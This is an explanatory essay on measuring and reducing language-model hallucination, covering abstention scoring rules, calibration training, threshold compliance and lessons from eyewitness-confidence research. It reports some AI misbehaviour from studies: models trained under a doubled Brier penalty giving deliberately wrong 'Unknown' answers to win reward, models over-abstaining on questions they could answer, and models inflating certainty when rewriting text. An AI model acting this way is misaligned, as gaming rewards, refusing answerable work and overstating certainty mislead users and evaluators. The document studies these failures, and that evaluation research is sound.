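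Suppose a user wants an answer only if its chance of being right exceeds some threshold, *t*. A tester can reward exactly that policy by giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t

This is positive only when p exceeds t, so a model that maximises its score answers exactly when the user wants it to. C. K. Chow published the underlying result in 1970, for systems that may classify an input or reject it.

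In their *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues use two other versions of the rule.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | 1 − t | −t | 0 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | t |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |

Adding t to each score in the first row gives the second row, and dividing the first row by 1 − t gives the third. Neither change affects which choice is best. In the third version, a wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. At t = 0, all three versions reduce to ordinary accuracy. A wrong answer then loses no points, so any guess with a chance of being right is better than abstaining.

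In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues published figures for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA's short factual questions. Both models are now outdated, but their results show how much the threshold matters. The score at a threshold t is the share of questions answered correctly minus t times the share answered, whether correctly or not.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
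|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 0.22 | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 0.24 | −0.26 | −0.65 |

The older o4-mini scores higher if errors carry no penalty, but GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher once t exceeds about 0.04. Even someone willing to accept an answer with a one-in-ten chance of being right should therefore prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini. At t = 0.5, both models do worse than one that declines every question, which would score 0. A model's score is positive only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds t, and that share was 46 percent for GPT-5-thinking-mini and 24 percent for o4-mini.

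The comparison is slightly unfair to both models because it applies different thresholds to one fixed set of answers, which the models gave without being told the penalty for a mistake.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may get 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so a method that replaces errors with abstentions can appear to make a model worse.

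Their remedy, which they call an open rubric, is to state the scoring rule in the question. They tested it on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time and a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. Each cell in the table gives the model's score without this check, then its score with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Accuracy, told to always guess | Right minus wrong, told that t = 0.5 |
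|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a stated rule, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated rule, it helped in every case. The middle column is weaker evidence than the last because it tests a different check. Abstaining makes no sense when the model must guess, so the researchers used a check that picks the better of two answers. The original check was also worthwhile when errors lost points but the models did not know about the penalty. Stating the rule also lets a cautious model show what it knows when there is no penalty for guessing.

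GPT-5-mini scored lower than the older o4-mini on SimpleQA because it was more cautious, not because it knew less. When the researchers reran GPT-5-mini on the test, it got 16.0 percent of the questions right, compared with 20.6 percent for o4-mini. When they added an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 percent right and o4-mini got 20.2 percent.

Users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, and the right threshold depends on the situation. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A test that always states the penalty can't measure whether a model can judge the stakes for itself.

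### Training with a penalty for errors

Developers can use the same scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier methods that do this. TruthRL gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.5. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each size of penalty. Both methods fix the threshold during training, so a user who wants more caution has to switch to another model.

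One extension is to state the threshold in the prompt, vary it during training, and change the penalty to match. When Wu et al. tried this, their model's hallucination rate stayed about the same at every threshold. He et al. attribute the failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

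Suppose that four of eight replies are right and four are wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the rewards are 1 and −1, and the algorithm leaves them unchanged. At 0.9, they are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5, so the algorithm also turns them into 1 and −1. The heavier penalty can make a difference only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare.

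He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. But the penalty t/(1 − t) then made training unstable, because it becomes enormous near t = 1. They started with the full penalty and gradually shrank all the rewards at high thresholds to the threshold rule's values of 1 − t, −t and 0. When they used those smaller rewards from the beginning, the model hardly distinguished one threshold from another.

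With the gradual schedule, a model with 4 billion parameters learned to abstain more often at higher thresholds. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19 percent to about 49 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still below the highest threshold of 90 percent.

The method did much better on mathematics than on obscure facts. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 30-billion-parameter version met every threshold. On a version of SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short of the threshold by 37 points on average, almost exactly as much as a model trained with no reward for abstaining. It scored better overall because it declined more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. It had not learned which of its answers to trust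 on arbitrary facts, where fluent fabrication is most common.

Training can also produce a model that never answers. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) began by studying this with a small program in a maze, which could head for a goal or retreat to a safe square. They gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, *c* for retreating and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. With one standard training method, the program stopped retreating when *c* was 0.1 and always retreated when *c* was 0.3 or more. Once nearly all attempts end the same way, training has little variation to learn from.

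Their solution is to maximise a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The first term falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training still strongly pushes a model that always abstains to try answering. In language models, the method cut wrong answers on AIME from 79.1 to 8.9 percent of problems, while the share solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points. One model was trained at five levels of caution, which the prompt expressed in words such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

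This objective only partly matches the threshold rule. Suppose a model would solve a problem with probability q whenever it tried. If q is at least c, the objective is highest when the model always tries, as under the threshold rule. If q is lower, the threshold rule has the model always abstain, but the objective is highest when the model tries a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. At c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, that fraction is a quarter.

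### Whether models obey a stated threshold

An open rubric is useful only if a model applies the threshold it states. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on four small open models at three stages of post-training, 12 versions in all. The questions used the wording proposed by Kalai and colleagues.

At t = 0.75, the models declined 20 percent of the questions on average. Moon then added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", and they declined 91 percent. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered the rate by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should raise it. The models were responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the threshold.

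Moon tested whether the models were applying the threshold properly to a poor estimate of their own chances of being correct. The test showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two other open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better when given the probability, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but their decisions about ordinary questions still barely changed with the threshold.

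These models have 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Moon's two larger models, at 32 billion, also changed little. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose. But all four scored below zero at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, so they too gave many answers they should have withheld. Writing "answer only if you are 90 percent sure" in a prompt therefore does not guarantee that nine in ten of the answers will be right.

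Moon also tried to train one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to respond to the threshold, using examples at 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31 percent of questions at 0.5 but only 17 percent at the more lenient 0.3, which was not in its training examples. At 0.75 it answered 1 percent, but more than 90 percent when Moon added the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words". A version trained at four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but the same request for brevity undid its caution too. He et al. used 30,000 training questions with thresholds spread across the whole range, which may be why their model followed the threshold better. They did not report whether an irrelevant instruction would change how often it answered.

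### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can avoid the problem by leaving the model unchanged and filtering its answers. Moon had each model give its best guess, then asked it in a new conversation whether that answer was correct and measured the probability it gave to "yes". Moon used questions with known answers to convert this into a chance of being right. The software showed an answer only if that chance exceeded the threshold t, so raising t could never let more answers through. It showed 46 percent of the answers at t = 0.5, 17 percent at 0.75 and 4 percent at 0.9.

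Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared such a filter with a trained one. They trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on 8,000 of the model's answers to recognise which were right. The average results on trivia questions, at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, were as follows:

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filter using the model's own judgement | 20.2% | 23.0% |
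| Trained filter | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The trained filter improved both figures, just as a witness can improve both by judging their own memories better. Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the threshold rule as the reward, but the results varied too much between training runs to show a benefit. They used the small rewards from the beginning and only 504 questions, so their result is at most weak evidence against He and colleagues' method.

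Filters are less reliable on unfamiliar questions. Terven and colleagues' trained filter scored slightly below zero on a second set of questions, so declining them all would have scored better. Moon's filter, which learned from common trivia, also scored below zero at t = 0.75 on a set that includes many obscure facts. A model's "yes" is probably less reliable when the questions are harder, so a developer should set up the filter with questions like those that users will ask.

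### How often current models make things up

The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests factual recall in law, health, software and other fields, without web search. Its prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the current version, reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined and those it got partly right.
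- The net score is 100 times the difference between right and wrong answers, divided by the number of questions.

The net score is the threshold rule at t = 0.5, multiplied by 200. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 percent. The difference between the two is the share of all questions that it answered wrongly, about 12 percent. The hallucination rate can be high even for an accurate model, because it covers only the questions that the model didn't get right. For Claude Fable 5.2 those are 21 percent of the total, and it gave wrong answers to 12 of that 21 percent, so its hallucination rate must be about 57 percent.

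Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8 percent, but it is a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions. A low rate shows only that a model seldom guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer, so a buyer also needs to look at accuracy. A model's score also depends on the threshold t. At t = 0.9, Fable 5.2's answers would score about −0.03, slightly worse than giving no answers, although the model might have answered differently if the prompt had stated that threshold.

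In November 2025 the best of 36 models had a net score of 4.8, and only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that declining every question would have earned fourth place. The gain since then is even larger than the difference in scores, because the new version of the test drops questions that had become too easy.

Invented references have also become much rarer. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if the effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. Of the findings, 44 percent had expired, 34 percent had weakened, 16 percent persisted and 6 percent had grown stronger. In one of the original studies, from 2023, 55 percent of ChatGPT's citations were fake. Given the same prompts,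 GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. The tendency to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it had also expired, but hallucinations in specialised fields and the invention of nonexistent software packages had only weakened.

References that older models invented remain in the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone refer to works that don't exist. Preprint servers and journals caught only a fraction of them. Papers that contain these citations can mislead a model that searches before it answers, even if the model no longer invents references.

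The way people ask for references also contributes to fabrication. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an audit of 69,557 citations from several models. None of 3,030 replies contained a formal citation unless the prompt requested one, so every fabricated reference followed a request to cite. Such a request works like a forced question if it doesn't let the model say it has no references. When at least three models gave the same citation, it was correct 95.6 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 16.5 percent. Looking up the reference is still a better check and usually takes less time than asking three models.

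### Detecting unnecessary abstentions

Penalties for errors can make a model too cautious. It *over-abstains* when it declines questions that it would have had a good enough chance of getting right. Error rates can't reveal this, because declining more questions only lowers them. A tester can detect it by combining free and forced report:

1. Ask a set of questions with known answers, state the threshold t, and allow the model to decline.
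2. Ask the declined questions again in new conversations, and require a best guess.
3. Work out what share of these guesses are right. If it is above t, the model declines too much.
4. Work out what share of the answers from the first step are right. If it is below t, the model answers too much.

Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, which allows a rough version of this test. The model left 63.2 percent of the questions unanswered when it was free to decline and 1.5 percent when it was told to guess. The additional answers raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong ones by 55.9. About 9 percent of the additional answers were therefore right, so declining was sensible for anyone with a threshold above 0.09. The same calculation gives about 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Both figures assume that the models' other answers stayed the same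 between the runs.

An average over all declined questions can hide over-abstention. At t = 0.5, with the line about abstaining in the prompt, OLMo 3 declined 483 of Moon's 500 questions. Its best guesses on those were right 32 percent of the time, so it passes the third step. But it could have done better by answering more of them. Across the 12 models, Moon's filter selected 46 percent of the same questions as worth answering at that threshold, and 71 percent of those answers were right. To find such cases, a tester can divide the declined questions by subject or by the model's confidence and check whether the model would have done well on any group.

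Moon also recommends checking how individual decisions change with the threshold. A model should not decline a question at 0.5 and answer it at 0.9, but decisions on up to 40 percent of the questions were inconsistent in this way. Another useful test is to change something irrelevant, such as the requested length, and see whether the model remains cautious.

The tester also has to decide what counts as an abstention. Some replies give no definite answer without ever saying "I don't know." For one model, a grader that judged the content of the whole reply counted 20 percent of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for an explicit abstention in the first sentence counted 1 percent.

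## Making stated confidence track accuracy

If a model states how likely each answer is to be right, readers can set their own thresholds for trusting it instead of relying on the model to decline to answer. This helps only if the answers it rates as more likely are right more often. Courts face the same problem with eyewitnesses, and psychologists have changed their minds about how well a witness's confidence indicates accuracy.

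### Confident witnesses

In 1985 Jennifer Thompson told an American court she was certain that Ronald Cotton had raped her. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. When Thompson first picked out his photograph, she hesitated for nearly five minutes before saying, "I think this is the guy." Her confidence grew after the police confirmed her choice. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that the legal system's mistake was to ignore her first, hesitant statement.

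Cases like Cotton's made courts distrust confidence altogether. By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 American convictions, and mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in over 70 percent of them. Experiments on lineups, in which police show a witness the suspect among *fillers* (people they know to be innocent), seemed to support this distrust. In a 1995 review of 30 experiments, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged only 0.41 among people who picked someone from the lineup. New Jersey's jury instructions now describe confidence as "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

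But a correlation can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated, as Peter Juslin and colleagues showed in 1996, because it also depends on how many witnesses use each level of confidence. A court needs to know how often a suspect picked with a given level of confidence is guilty. Wixted and Wells reanalysed 15 experiments to measure this. When witnesses gave their confidence as 0 to 20 percent, 63.7 percent of their identifications of a suspect were correct, compared with 97.1 percent when they gave it as 90 to 100 percent. The culprit was usually in half of the lineups, so about 50 percent of suspect identifications would have been correct if witnesses had chosen at random. These figures leave out witnesses who picked a filler, since the police already know that fillers are innocent.

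The result applies to a witness's first identification under good conditions:

1. The lineup contains only one suspect.
2. The suspect does not stand out from the fillers.
3. The officer warns the witness that the culprit may not be there.
4. The officer who runs the lineup does not know which person is the suspect.
5. The officer records the witness's confidence immediately.

Unfair lineups make confident identifications much less reliable. In a 2015 experiment, witnesses who gave the highest rating on a seven-point confidence scale were right every time they picked the suspect from a fair lineup, but only 80 percent of the time when the lineup was biased against an innocent suspect.

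In real cases nobody knows for certain who is guilty, but researchers can estimate witnesses' accuracy from how often they pick fillers, the lineup members known to be innocent. In a study of 348 Houston lineups, each with five fillers, highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. If witnesses are as likely to pick an innocent suspect as any one filler, about three of the 72 suspect identifications were wrong and 96 percent were correct. The estimate assumes that the lineups were fair, and a check on 30 of them supported this.

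Accuracy also depends on how often police put a guilty person in the lineup. In the fair lineups of the 2015 experiment, confident identifications would remain more than 90 percent accurate until the share of lineups with a guilty suspect fell below 35 percent, which is the estimated share in Houston. The share may be lower elsewhere, because more than a third of American investigators in a national survey thought they needed no evidence against a person before putting them in a lineup.

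### What feedback does to confidence

In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield had witnesses pick someone from a lineup that did not contain the culprit, so every choice was wrong. They told some of the witnesses, "Good, you identified the suspect." Later they asked everyone how confident they had been at the time. Those who had heard the comment remembered being more confident, having a better view of the culprit and paying more attention. Most of them denied that the comment had influenced them, but it had affected them as much as it affected those who said it had.

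A later analysis combined 23 such studies with 7,000 participants, according to Florida Tech. Confirming a mistaken choice raised confidence by about one standard deviation. The effect is smaller for correct choices, so feedback makes accurate and mistaken witnesses harder to tell apart. Feedback still distorted memories when it came 48 hours after the identification, according to NSF, the American agency that funded some of the work. Thompson wrote in 2000 that she had been "completely confident" when she first chose Cotton's photograph.

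Officers should therefore ask witnesses how confident they are at the first test, before they hear anything about their choice. Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026), in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups*, report that current guidance applies this to every response, including when a witness chooses a filler or rejects the whole lineup.

### How often the conditions hold

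The main critics accept that early doubt is a warning. In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) object to the stronger claim that high initial confidence outweighs everything else in a case. Garrett had examined the trial records of 161 people whom eyewitnesses had misidentified and DNA tests later cleared. Only four of those cases had a recording of the entire identification procedure. In 34 of the 161 cases (21 percent), witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. Wixted and Wells cite Garrett's work to support their statement that witnesses initially identified most such people with low confidence. Garrett and his co-authors reply to similar claims by saying that nobody knows how confident the witnesses were at first, because the police rarely recorded it and testimony about it came much later.

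They also point out that a first lineup may not be a witness's first exposure to the suspect. Someone who has seen an arrested man's photograph in a newspaper may then pick him from a perfectly run lineup with complete confidence. Witnesses also differ in how accurate they are when confident. In one study, people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60 percent of the time when they were 100 percent confident.

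Exonerations can't settle how reliable confident witnesses are, since they include only the mistakes that came to light. The experiments can measure reliability, but they don't show how often police meet the conditions, and some American agencies still don't record initial confidence. Some evidence suggests that confidence is informative even under poorer conditions. *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups* (2026) examined cases from two American police agencies in which officers showed the witness a single suspect with no fillers. More confident identifications tended to come with stronger independent evidence of guilt, although "probably the person" was about as good a sign as full certainty.

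### Calibration and sensitivity

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions and get 60 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 60 percent. Model B gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 90 percent, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 30 percent, and 15 of those are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, because the share of right answers at each confidence level matches that level. But a reader who wants only answers that are at least 80 percent likely to be right can use 50 from model B and none from model A.

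Model B has more metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It scores 0.81, while model A rates every answer the same and so scores 0.5, which is chance.

The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. For each answer, the tester takes the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Model A's is:

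0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

Model B scores 0.09 on its confident answers and 0.21 on the others, an average of 0.15.

Sensitivity is not enough either. A third model, Model C, also gets 60 right, and its stated confidence is 99 percent for every right answer and 95 percent for every wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
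| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.36 |

The calibration error in the table is the *expected calibration error*, a standard measure. To compute it, the tester sorts answers into ten bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

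Model C misleads anyone who trusts its confidence ratings, but a developer with an answer key could correct them by replacing every "95 percent" with "0 percent". No such correction is possible for model A, because its ratings contain no information about which answers are wrong.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards the true probability

A scoring rule is *proper* if a respondent gets the best expected score by stating the true probability of being right. Suppose that probability is p and the stated confidence is q. The expected Brier score is:

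p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The respondent can't change the first term on the right without finding a better answer. The second term is smallest when q equals p. If the respondent has a 70 percent chance of being right, stating 70 percent confidence gives an expected score of 0.21. Claiming certainty raises the score to 0.30, and stating 50 percent raises it to 0.25.

If the penalty were the unsquared distance between confidence and outcome, a respondent with a 70 percent chance of being right would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70 percent and only 0.30 by claiming certainty. Training a model with that penalty would teach it to exaggerate.

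### Training models to state their confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score in reinforcement learning. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an unsure model loses nothing by sounding certain. In the paper's method, RLCR, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a numerical confidence. A program checks the answer and subtracts from the usual reward the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome.

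| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |

The expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the answer's chance of being right and q is the model's stated confidence. A model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance. If one answer has a 70 percent chance of being right and another 20 percent, the average reward for stating the true chance is 0.49 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

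Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require a model to combine facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

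| Model | Right, familiar task | Calibration error | Sensitivity | Right, new tasks | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, with a second model to rate answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

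Training with the usual reward left the model's confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR improved both calibration and sensitivity with almost no loss of accuracy. The sensitivity carried over to new tasks, but the calibration carried over much less well. On those tasks, stated confidence differed from accuracy by an average of 21 points, which is too much for anyone to take a stated "90 percent" literally on an unfamiliar subject.

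The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Asking the model trained with the usual reward to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on the familiar task only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its error only to 0.09 and cut the length of its replies by more than half. A developer who wants shorter replies can therefore skip the analysis and keep most of the benefit.

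RLCR does not make a model's judgements fully consistent. Damani and colleagues asked the model the same question several times and added up the confidence it gave to each different answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100 percent. It stayed close to 100 percent on the familiar task but often exceeded it on new ones. In a separate experiment on mathematics, they first trained the model on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by another model. This gave the best calibration on new tasks, but accuracy on those tasks was 43.8 percent, compared with 47.8 percent before any training.

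### Rewards that teach a model to fail

A proper scoring rule is a dangerous reward on its own, because a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested whether models learn to do this. Each reward scheme they compared uses two functions of the stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong answers.

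The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness with the Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
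| Correctness with twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness with the logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the penalty changes the expected reward for an honest answer to p(2p − 1), where p is the chance of being right, so the expected reward is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question with a 30 percent chance, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. The model accordingly lost more than half of its right answers on hard questions but only about a sixth on easy ones. Towards the end of training, some of its replies were simply "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

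Such a reply is an honest abstention when the necessary paragraph is missing, as it was for some of these questions. But the model trained for correctness alone answered about twice as many hard questions correctly, so the other model was also abstaining on questions it could have answered, which its calibration figures would not show.

The incentive does not always have this effect. Doubling the penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, BigMath, but reduced it to almost zero on another, DeepMath-103K. Tan, Lin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. A developer should therefore compare the model's accuracy with that of a model trained only for correctness, separately for easy and hard questions.

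They also prove which schemes never reward a deliberate error. One family, which includes the RLCR reward, comes from taking the abstention penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed and averaging it over many thresholds. Other members of the family penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, or the reverse, and in most of the experiments the models erred in the direction the theory predicts. Penalising overconfidence more heavily could be useful in medicine, for example, where a falsely confident answer may do more harm than a needlessly hesitant one. However, it may also lower accuracy. Under the scheme that most favours underconfidence, accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems fell from 53 to 33 percent, although in theory the scheme gives the model no reason to answer badly.

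Both studies used small models (7 billion parameters or fewer) and questions with a single right answer that a program could check. A long report contains many claims, some only partly right, and its author usually expresses confidence in words.

### From "may" to "is"

A radiologist writes that extra space behind the breastbone may be due to a chronic lung disease, among other possibilities. A model asked to paraphrase the sentence writes that the disease is the cause. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term *certainty distortion* for a change in how certain a text sounds after a rewrite that should preserve its meaning. This differs from a calibration problem because the rewrite should match the source's certainty, even if the source is overconfident.

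The researchers had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings, either as a paraphrase or as a news report, and 800 sentences from radiology reports, either as a paraphrase or in simple language for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether each rewrite or its source sounded more certain, without being told which was which. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

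People find this judgement difficult. The 129 volunteers who rated 240 of the pairs agreed only weakly with one another (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The judge model's ratings correlated better with the group average (0.47) than a typical volunteer's did (0.34). The percentages below are therefore rough, especially since they include slight differences.

| Task | Lowest share of rewrites with changed certainty | Highest |
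|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase a scientific finding | 37.5% | 64.0% |
| Report it as news | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase a radiology sentence | 24.3% | 38.3% |
| Simplify it for a patient | 12.5% | 26.8% |

When the models changed the stated certainty, most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. In news reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite tended to replace cautious wording with phrases such as "scientists have discovered". Earlier studies found that journalists also inflated about 30 percent of the scientific findings they covered. The models may have learned to overstate certainty when they learned the style of news reports, much as they fitted events to the conventions of a story when asked to retell the news.

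Small changes in certainty can add up when a text is paraphrased repeatedly. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical sentences, 20 percent sounded more certain than the original after one round and 40 percent after five. A clinical note that several programs summarise in turn could lose its "possibly" even if each summary looks acceptable beside the previous one, so any check should compare the final text with the first. Telling the models to preserve the original level of certainty reduced the problem but did not remove it, and making them always choose the most probable next token made it worse.

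*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines how chatbots answer the public's questions. Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive political questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several presented a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

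A date or a place would have improved these answers more than a probability. Writing "the rule in England, as of March, is" instead of "the rule is" would have made the report faithful. Full Fact's results show that a confident answer may change from one day to the next, but they do not show how well calibrated the chatbots are, because none of its five criteria compares stated confidence with accuracy. In a separate trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, including assurances from several chatbots that an AI-generated picture of a broken aircraft window was real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, often by citing Full Fact's articles, while others repeated the error.

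### Which witness rules carry over

To apply the rule about timing, a tester can ask the model for a confidence rating in the same reply as its answer. A user's reaction becomes part of the context, so a rating given after "Good, that's right" may depend on the praise. Asking early also keeps the original figure in the conversation, so there is no need to ask the model to recall it. The witness experiments don't show that praise inflates a model's confidence, but a tester can find out because a conversation, unlike a witness, can be copied. The tester copies it just after the answer, adds praise to one copy, doubt to another and a neutral remark to a third, and asks each copy how confident the model was when it answered.

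Blind questioning also applies to models, so a request for a confidence rating should be as neutral as any other follow-up question. Questions with known answers can serve the same purpose as fillers. In Houston, the researchers used visible errors to estimate hidden ones. A user with 200 documents to search can likewise add some questions they have already checked and see how often the model is wrong when it gives 90 percent confidence. The estimate holds only if the checked questions are about as hard as the rest. RLCR's calibration error of 0.03 on the familiar task and 0.21 on new ones shows how much that can matter.

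The main assumption behind the witness rules, that confidence tracks accuracy, does not carry over to language models. Wixted and Wells regard a strong link between the two as natural in adults, so good procedure only has to protect it. Qwen2.5 7B had almost no such link before training and none after training with the usual reward, although nobody had given it misleading feedback. Low confidence is always a reason to doubt a witness, but it is uninformative in a model without that link. Careful questioning can't create the link, so a developer has to train it into the model or add a separate filter.

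A tester can measure how well one model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy by asking it thousands of questions and plotting accuracy against stated confidence. Psychologists can draw such a curve only for groups of witnesses, so a court can't know how closely a particular witness follows it. The model's curve is valid only for the version, instructions and kind of question tested, and the developer has to measure it again when any of these changes.

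## Checking a model's account of work it has done

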